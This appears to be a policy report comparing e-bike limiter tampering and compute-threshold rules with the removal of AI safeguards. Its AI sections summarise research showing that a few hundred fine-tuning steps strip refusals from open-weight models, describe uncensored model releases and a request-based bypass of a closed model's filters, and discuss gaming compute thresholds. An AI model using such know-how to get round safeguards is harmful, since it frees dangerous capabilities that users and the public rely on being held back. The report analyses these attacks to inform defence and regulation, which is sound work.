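The signatories can make their own products harder to alter. When they renewed the commitment in September 2026, they published a technical benchmark, which Jenkins summarises. An adequate system accepts only software updates with a valid cryptographic signature and blocks a return to older versions. The motor, controller and battery verify one another, and the software checks that readings from several sensors are consistent. Systems that rely on a single signal fail the benchmark, as do those that let the owner change the limit through an app, a service menu or a combination of buttons.

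A limiter that the owner can switch off in a menu does little to restrict the bike. Regulators can use the benchmark to tell such bikes from properly protected ones, but it is currently voluntary.

Some makers went further years ago and penalized tampering. Bosch introduced software for its 2020 motors that sharply reduces the motor's assistance when it detects tampering. Kit sellers responded with new versions designed to avoid detection. Each round raises the cost of tuning and may put off casual users, but a faulty sensor could also slow the bike of an owner who hasn't tampered with it. Kaether notes that even when the software misses tampering on the road, motor makers can usually find signs of it later and refuse to repair the system.

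### Penalties, sales bans and roadside checks

France punishes the sale, installation or use of a kit with a fine of up to €30,000 and up to a year in prison, according to Kaether. A severe maximum penalty deters few people who don't expect the police to catch them. A rider with a one in a thousand chance per year of paying the full fine faces an expected cost of €30 a year, although the possibility of prison might deter them more.

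Kits are hard to detect because they usually sit inside the motor housing and the rider can often switch them off. In Augsburg, police noticed one man only because he rode past a patrol car at 45 km/h, drunk and without a helmet. He later admitted that his kit was set to assist up to 99.9 km/h.

Targeting sellers is more practical, since there are far fewer of them and they have to advertise. In 2024, California banned the sale of products that raise an e-bike's speed beyond the legal limits, and in 2025 it extended the ban to apps. When Kaether interviewed Brust in 2024, Germany still allowed shops to sell kits because an owner could lawfully use one on private land, which gives sellers an easy excuse. Online trade weakens any national ban, and many sellers are outside Europe, so the industry wants an EU-wide ban. In New York, the mayor ordered 42 online retailers to stop selling illegal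 high-speed vehicles in the city (ebiketips' *New York mayor Zohran Mamdani issues cease-and-desist order to online retailers* (2026)). The British government may also act against conversion kits, according to ebiketips' *Burnham promises ‘tougher regulations’ on "e-bikes that are running at excess speeds"* (2026).

Roadside tests would raise the chance of detection. According to Cycling Scotland's *The truth about e-bikes*, Dutch police already test suspicious bikes routinely and can fine the owner or confiscate the bike. The German company EMEC-Prototyping plans to begin sales in summer 2027 of a portable test bench that fits in a patrol car.

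The test's accuracy matters a great deal because most bikes are legal. Suppose 10% of bikes are tuned, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly fails 5% of legal bikes. If police test 1,000 bikes at random, they will catch 90 tuned ones and wrongly accuse 45 owners, a third of everyone who fails. Testing only bikes that an officer has seen going suspiciously fast would greatly improve the ratio. An error can lead police to destroy a legal bike. ebiketips' *Police seize and destroy delivery cyclist’s legal e-bike hired through council-funded scheme* (2026) reports that police in Birmingham destroyed a cargo bike that campaigners say was legal, after a test the campaigners called bogus. The police said the rider had no insurance, which a legal e-bike doesn't need.

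Brust suggests a cheaper method, which is to have every motor record how much energy it used over the last few kilometres and let police read the figure. By the formula above, riding at 40 km/h takes about twice as much energy per kilometre as riding at 25 km/h. But climbing a 5% slope at 25 km/h takes three times as much as riding on the flat at the same speed, so a courier in a hilly city could be wrongly suspected of removing the limiter. The reading would also have to include speed or gradient.

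### California's test of what a machine can do

California enacted SB 1167 on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). The law bans riding a two- or three-wheeler on public roads if its motor alone can push it past 20 mph, unless it belongs to a vehicle class the state recognises and allows there. Police may remove the vehicle. Some parts of the law depend on AB 2346 also being enacted.

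The June version of the bill addressed bikes sold with an unlockable mode. It applied the riding ban to devices with several speed settings, even if one setting limited them to 20 mph, and to devices the maker had labelled for off-road use. It also prohibited selling a vehicle as an e-bike if the manufacturer intended the buyer to modify it to exceed the legal speed or power limits.

Under such a rule, a slow mode no longer makes a fast machine legal. Almost any motor can go faster after enough work, so a test of capability alone could catch bikes that were never meant to exceed the limit. The rule avoids this by referring to the manufacturer's intention, but officials then have to prove intent, as they did with Ford's vans. Advertisements for a hidden fast mode would be good evidence.

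To improve the statistics, the law also requires police crash reports to include the details on the machine's label or state that it had none. Only physical shops may sell and install replacement class labels, and they must first check that the labels match the bike.

### Mopeds, motorcycles and the double-power rule

Moped riders were removing limiters long before e-bikes became common. A 1997 European directive required measures against tampering on mopeds and smaller motorcycles, and required the Commission to study whether they worked. For the resulting study, *Anti Tampering Devices relating to Two or Three Wheeled Motor Vehicles* (2003), the German testing company TÜV Nord sent questionnaires to manufacturers, kit dealers and authorities across Europe. It received few replies and found that no useful statistics existed. Europe had about 28 million mopeds and motorcycles by then, but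 nobody knew how much tampering the law had prevented in the years it had been in force.

Regulation 168/2013 now requires makers to protect the engines of mopeds and all but the most powerful motorcycles against tampering. Pedelecs are exempt, and their protection comes from the product standard EN 15194 and a set of reproducible tampering tests that the European standards body issued in 2023.

For motorcycles, European licensing law instead limits how much power a rider can gain by removing the limiter. The intermediate A2 licence covers motorcycles of up to 35 kW, with no more than 0.2 kW per kilogram. A maker may meet the power limit by restricting a more powerful model, but that model may have no more than double the power of the restricted version. A 35 kW version can therefore derive from a 70 kW motorcycle but not from a 150 kW one. Without this rule, a new rider could remove the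 limiter from the 150 kW model and have more than four times the permitted power.

The rule works even if every limiter fails, because the underlying hardware is only moderately more powerful than the licence allows. But it also creates a second threshold at 70 kW. Kawasaki, for instance, sells its 92 kW Z900 in a 70 kW version that A2 riders can have restricted to 35 kW. If that version differs from the full one mainly in its settings, an owner who removes both restrictions gets well over double the power the licence allows. How well the rule works therefore depends on whether "derived from" refers to the version on paper or to the engine itself.

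Japan recently made its moped class depend more on limiters. The moped licence used to cover engines of up to 50 cc, but stricter emission standards made these engines uneconomic to build. Since April 2025 the licence has also covered machines of up to 125 cc if their power doesn't exceed 4 kW, though riders must still keep to 30 km/h. Manufacturers can now adapt engines they already make for the larger class, many of which produce about twice as much power when unrestricted. Removing the restriction would leave the rider on a motorcycle that the moped licence doesn't cover.

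## Removing safeguards from AI models by fine-tuning

AI developers also release products that can do more than users are meant to get from them. A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, which may include a good deal of virology and computer security. The developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. This later training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves what it has learned in place. Like the cutoff on an e-bike, the refusals hold back an ability that is still there, and someone who can alter the model may be able to remove them.

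### How little it takes

Safeguards are easy to remove because fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities, according to earlier research by Jain and colleagues cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which makes an ability look as if it has gone. A little more training on a related task can then bring the ability back.

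According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred training steps, and often fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters. At the rate in their experiments, 500 steps would process about 15 million tokens, or less than 0.003% of the model's original training text.

The model also keeps its other abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the refusals from its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in a test before release. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed about the same.

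One of the biology tests that OpenAI's researchers ran has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts. Some of that gain came from the extra training, but the original score gave almost no indication of what the model knew.

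Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Not all of these versions are meant for harm. One of their examples is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained mainly to answer questions censored in China. Wallace and colleagues don't give a total, and a count of published versions would miss those that people keep private.

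### Attacking a model before releasing it

Developers of open models have often reported how reliably the released version refuses unsafe requests. These results are of limited use if an attacker alters the model first, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker modified it. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. They used OpenAI's best methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

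In biology, the altered model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average.

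In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and training on hacking exercises didn't fix them. Without hints, no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The safeguards had failed completely, but the model's underlying capabilities were low enough for OpenAI to go ahead with the release.

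This kind of test is much more informative than a refusal rate, though it can still underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little specialised training data and gave the model only basic tools. Attackers can also apply methods invented later to the same weights, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

OpenAI also relied partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while open models as a group become very dangerous.

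Open models have since become much better at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The testers didn't have to remove any safeguards first, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

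### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing but ordinary material does not. Another, latent adversarial training, alters the model's internal signals during training to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well despite this.

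Both methods are useful against someone who only types requests, but they have done much worse against people who can change the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues report that safety training of this general kind has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. They left out TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. Earlier tests had found that TAR also struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and weaker at unrelated tasks.

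If the wrapper explanation is right, this is so difficult because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model and the developer is trying to block every route back to it. An attacker needs to find only one route, and can keep trying on a private copy until the money runs out.

### A smaller motor

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. This is closer to fitting an e-bike with a smaller motor, because the model is less capable of causing harm even if an attacker removes its refusals.

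O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents on sensitive topics from some of the training sets. A simple filter flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

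The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking and similar training could withstand.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still took little computing. By a standard estimate, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One A100 chip could perform them in 11 hours at its full rated speed, or in less than a day and a half at a third of that speed. The attacker in OpenAI's test, with at least $1 million to spend, could afford thousands of times as much computing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist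 a well-funded attacker.

Filtering also failed when the request or a search tool supplied the dangerous facts, because the models could use them without having learned them in training. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two defences work better together. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with outside information.

Removing only part of the relevant training data may achieve very little. OpenAI had filtered hazardous content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Its researchers expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally. They are different models, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that a model may learn nearly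 as much from half of a very large body of text as from all of it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a more direct comparison in October 2026, when it announced an improved version of K3. During development, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that some of the skill came from security material in the general training data and some from security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights in November but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

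*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covers a test that compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Each model had up to three attempts to take control of real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws. The article gives scores for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
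| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

The effect was probably so modest for two reasons. First, hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas many dangerous facts in biology have little use elsewhere. Second, the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model started with anything K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of training.

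Moonshot's test measured the model as released, but not how much further training an attacker would need to recover the missing 9.5 percentage points. That amount matters most for comparing data removal with a limiter. If a few hundred steps were enough, data removal would offer little more protection than refusals do.

Moonshot justifies the release mainly by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It didn't want an open model to advance what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. But this is the marginal-risk argument again, and under it the next developer can release a slightly more capable open model each time the best closed models improve. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking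 old code that nobody has reviewed for security. This benefit is real, and deeper cuts would reduce it.

### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

A company that never publishes its model's weights can keep safeguards in place much more easily. Users send requests to its servers and receive answers, so they can't fine-tune the model unless the company lets them. The company can also put safeguards outside the model, where changes to the weights would not affect them.

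Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that have a weaker model answer requests that touch on certain risky subjects. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests too.

This lets developers sell the same model with different limits to different people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. As with motorcycle licences, the limits depend on the user. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who need some of the abilities that the ordinary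 versions block.

A developer in this position can also correct mistakes after release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned to the market in July 2026 after a technique for bypassing the safeguards had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had also been blocking too much harmless biology, and the next month it reduced those blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot can't tighten or loosen safeguards in this way for people who run their own copies of K3.1 Pro.

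Keeping a model's weights on a server doesn't prevent all misuse. The July episode shows that users can sometimes get past a safeguard with a cleverly written request, without access to the weights. An approved customer could misuse Mythos. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without its external safeguards and can also fine-tune away its refusals. This is one reason the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, as the European Commission points out.

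Some developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's own servers. The developer can then inspect the training material and test the modified model before anyone uses it. The developer may also carry more legal responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer has modified the model.

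### Classing a model without its safeguards

Under European law, a pedelec counts as a bicycle as long as its limiter works, whatever the motor could do without it. But safeguards that make an AI model refuse dangerous requests don't take it out of the systemic-risk class if its training compute is above the threshold.

A provider that contests the classification has to supply the evidence. It can use test results or details of how it built the model to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept the argument that an advanced model is safe because of the provider's existing or planned mitigations. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the mitigations are part of how the provider must deal with them. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

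Refusal training is roughly like a limiter, and selecting training data is roughly like fitting a smaller motor. Refusal training can't change a model's class, but the Commission wants to know how a provider selected its training data because that affects what the model can do. A provider that removed one dangerous subject from the data probably still wouldn't get its model reclassified, because the legal test compares the model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and a model without much virology could match them in nearly everything else.

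The rule prevents one form of boundary gaming, in which a company adds a weak safeguard, claims a lighter tier and leaves users to remove the safeguard. Anthropic also couldn't use Fable's safeguards to justify putting it in a lighter class than Mythos. The American chip rules of 2022 similarly covered chips that a user could reprogram to exceed the limit. Government testers at UK AISI / CAISI likewise switched off the external safeguards on American closed models before comparing them with K3, because they wanted to know the most each model could do.

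Classing products by what they could do puts a provider with excellent safeguards in the same tier as one with poor safeguards, so the tier itself gives providers no reason to improve them. The duties attached to the tier have to provide that incentive. The same approach would be far more disruptive for e-bikes, because a strict test of potential speed would reclassify millions of bicycles as mopeds, while the AI threshold affects only a few, mostly wealthy companies.

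The person who removes the safeguards will rarely have any of these duties, because such a small change is far below the Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. This leaves the original provider to plan for it. The Commission reasons that a provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications by others will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones. A company that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model would therefore struggle to justify relying on refusals alone, because researchers have often removed them.

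### Where the e-bike comparison fails

Each tuned e-bike needs its own kit or software change, so 100 kits alter at most 100 bikes. An AI model needs altering only once, because the person who does it can publish the result for everyone else to download, which takes no technical skill. The cost of the first alteration is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up with an unprotected model. Even if removing a safeguard cost $1 million, one person who paid and shared the result could make the unprotected model available to everyone.

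Surveys of how many people modify their product are also less useful for AI models than for e-bikes. If 10% of e-bikes are tuned, the danger on the roads is roughly ten times what it would be at 1%. Most people who download an uncensored AI model may only ask it rude questions, while nearly all the danger comes from a few who want to cause serious harm and now have a capable assistant.

Those few are also hard to find. Police can notice a speeding bicycle, but the authorities can't notice someone running an altered model on a private computer until that person uses its output. The chance of being caught before any harm occurs is close to zero, so heavier penalties for altering a model would deter even less than they do for e-bikes. The practical drawbacks are also smaller, since an altered model doesn't wear out faster the way a tuned bike does.

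A pedelec tuned to assist at 45 km/h instead of 25 hits with about three times the energy. That can kill someone, but a single crash rarely hurts more than a few people. A model that helped someone spread a disease or attack many companies at once could hurt far more. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about road injuries, because it comes mainly from tests of what models can do, not from recorded harm. However, if regulators waited for similar records of harm from AI, people would already have copied the weights.

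## What AI compute thresholds count and what they leave out

Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that it barely changes the model's training total. The computing behind larger gains in capability can also be left out of the total, depending on how regulators count. A developer near a threshold has to know whether to include the computing used for failed experiments, for generating training text with another model, or for training an older model that it merged into the new one. The European Commission answered these questions for the AI Act in its July 2025 guidelines, and it bases its enforcement on them.

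### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers may use any sufficiently accurate method, and the Commission describes two. One starts from the model's design. For a large "dense" language model, in which every parameter helps process every token, training compute is approximately

C = 6PD

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

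The other method starts from the hardware:

C = NLHU

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them would take about 26 days to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two methods can agree closely. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), a draft for public comment, applied both to a small language model. The design method gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP and the hardware method gave 2.1 × 10^22, a difference of 6%.

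Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The April draft counted only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, could therefore also reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP by training on 30 trillion tokens. The July guidelines offer the 6PD shortcut only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but counting the operations actually performed gives the same result.

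AI compute thresholds count all operations equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, so a developer can't lower its training total just by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. US chip controls, by contrast, multiply a chip's speed by bit length.

The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The stricter April draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. Under the 30% margin, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, so it isn't free to choose the lowest defensible number. But if it is unsure of its utilisation, it could still favour a lower estimate, and the Commission would struggle to prove bad faith.

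### What goes into the total

The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its annex gives examples of what to include and leave out when comparing a model's compute with the 10^25 threshold. Synthetic data here means training material that an AI model generated.

| Compute spent on | Counted? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First training run, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes | Directly changes the model |
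| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes discarded samples; if a developer keeps 10 out of 100, all 100 count |
| Training older models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Covers merging models and starting from existing weights |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | May be impossible to distinguish from other public data |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | Helps only through what people learn from it |
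| Evaluations and simulated attacks on the model | No | Diagnoses problems without improving capabilities |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Listed without a reason |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | Listed without a reason |

Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model used another model, with a trillion parameters, to write one trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That compute counts only if the developer keeps the text private, in which case the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the law presumes systemic risk. Publishing the text would bring the total back to 9 × 10^24 and remove the presumption without changing the model.

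Publishing the data lets competitors train on it too, but a developer might still prefer that to the systemic-risk duties. Publishing it only to lower the count would be boundary gaming. The Commission made the exclusion because a developer that downloads text from the internet can't tell which parts a machine wrote. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated the text itself and knows how much compute it used, but the annex makes no exception for this case.

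The rule on discarded samples is stricter. A developer that generated ten trillion tokens with the same model and kept the best trillion would have to count 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, before training began.

The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose, uses a narrower total. It includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, had recommended a similar default, with specific exclusions. It warned that the law's phrase "cumulative compute" is hard to apply because developers now mix training, data generation and inference.

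### The teacher's compute in distillation

Lawyers and researchers have disagreed about whether a distilled model's compute total includes the compute used to train its teacher. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the July guidelines, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), states that distilled versions "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also interprets the Commission's earlier draft as counting teacher models.

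The July annex contradicts this. It lists compute used to train "parent" models for distillation as something developers need not count. The narrower count for the 10^23 threshold also excludes this compute, because training the parent model doesn't update the student model's parameters.

DLA Piper may still be right about the result in some cases. The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model, so a company that distils its own systemic-risk model may not be able to claim that the smaller version is a new model. This restriction doesn't apply to a company that distils someone else's model.

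The compute a teacher model uses to generate training data for a student still counts toward the student's total if the data stays private. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter student trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a trillion-parameter teacher generated one trillion of those tokens, the total rises to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher is not included, so the total would be the same whether that training took 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

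A model whose training compute totals less than 10^25 FLOP can still belong in the heavier tier. A distilled model would, for example, if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute, so officials would have to discover such a model themselves.

### The one-third rule for modifiers

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider alters a model. This downstream modifier normally becomes the provider of the altered model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is five trillion tokens of further training, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

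The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of extra text takes more compute for a larger model. The April draft had used fixed amounts, and switching to a ratio made the rule much looser for large models.

| Original training compute | Limit under the July 2025 rule | April draft, ordinary duties | April draft, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 3 × 10^21 | About 10^25 |
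| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | About 3 × 10^21 | 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 3 × 10^21 | About 3 × 10^24 |

Under the July rule, a company could normally add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold, to the largest of these models without becoming a provider.

The change also opened a gap just below the threshold. A company that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the 9 × 10^24 model brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The April draft would have presumed that this company was the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew or should have known the original figure. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because it was below the threshold. The July section on modifiers no longer contains this test. Because the company has added only 22%, it normally has no provider duties. The same gap exists for any original model between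 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding up to a third can take the total over the threshold.

A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute must use a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, this would lower the limit from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of ninety. A developer that publishes its training compute therefore gives its customers much more freedom to modify the model.

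Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the one-third rule now applies only to downstream modifiers. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model needs to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

DLA Piper doubts that the threshold should be a third of the original model's training compute. Its lawyers have seen institutions quickly change the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with far less. They suggest that such a change could be "significant", which is the underlying test, well before the modifier reaches a third. The European Commission seems unlikely to treat smaller modifications as significant often, since its FAQ describes the threshold as deliberately high and says modifiers become providers only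 in exceptional circumstances.

### How California and New York add up compute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count the compute used for later fine-tuning together with the original training run, instead of using a ratio. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold in both laws.

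An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would not have covered this model, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 avoids the problem.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but New York dropped that clause. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold in New York, as in the EU, even if its teacher model was far above it.

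### Four ways to gain capability for less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could let developers build more capable models without crossing a threshold. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines and California passed SB 53, and regulators have since dealt with some of the gaps they found.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under the EU guidelines |
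|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 14% of the original compute | Counts in full for the original developer; for others, matters above one-third |
| Reusing a trained model, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Teacher's training excluded |
| Expanding a trained model | 20–76% less training compute | Both stages of training count |
| Using more inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 99% of training compute | Excluded unless it produces private training data |

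These estimates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. Many also used models far smaller than those near today's thresholds.

**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a way to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that would reliably make a model better in general. They used a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its training compute. In this one, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, enough to stand out from random variation, a developer needs

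0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. They rounded this to 15% and proposed counting fine-tuning above that level.

The 14% figure comes from a scaling law for initial training on general text, not from measurements of fine-tuning. Applying it to fine-tuning assumes that fine-tuning works like more of the same training. Well-chosen fine-tuning can achieve more with less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to when fine-tuning starts to resemble a continuation of the first training run, but not a safe limit for dangerous skills.

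Distillation is one way to reuse a trained model. Pistillo and Villalobos also consider kickstarting and reincarnation, two reinforcement learning methods in which a trained system helps a new one learn faster. They estimate that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. If so, a model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained from scratch at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

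Much of the evidence for the savings from distillation compares model sizes. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from. But a smaller model can also be less capable, so its size doesn't tell us how much compute distillation saves at the same level of ability. In a more direct comparison, using data from a distillation method called MiniLLM, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

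The results for the other two methods are closer to tenfold. A kickstarted system needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match an earlier system, but only by a factor of two to five when the goal was to surpass it. It's uncertain how well these results apply to general-purpose language models.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. They note that this would depend on how thoroughly regulators check for unreleased models. The Commission's decision to exclude the teacher's compute makes the arrangement more attractive, although a company that uses the teacher in an essential business process may count as having placed it on the market.

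In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute.

The 76% result came from an image model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base, an early language model, and 60% on a small GPT model. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, roughly 1/900 as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, so the saving for a modern model could be quite different.

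If expanding a smaller model into a larger one halved the compute a developer needed, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that normally takes 1.8 × 10^25. The Commission counts the training of the smaller model, because the larger one starts from its weights. A developer therefore can't expand a model to keep earlier computing out of the count, but it can benefit from the efficiency, as it would from any better training method.

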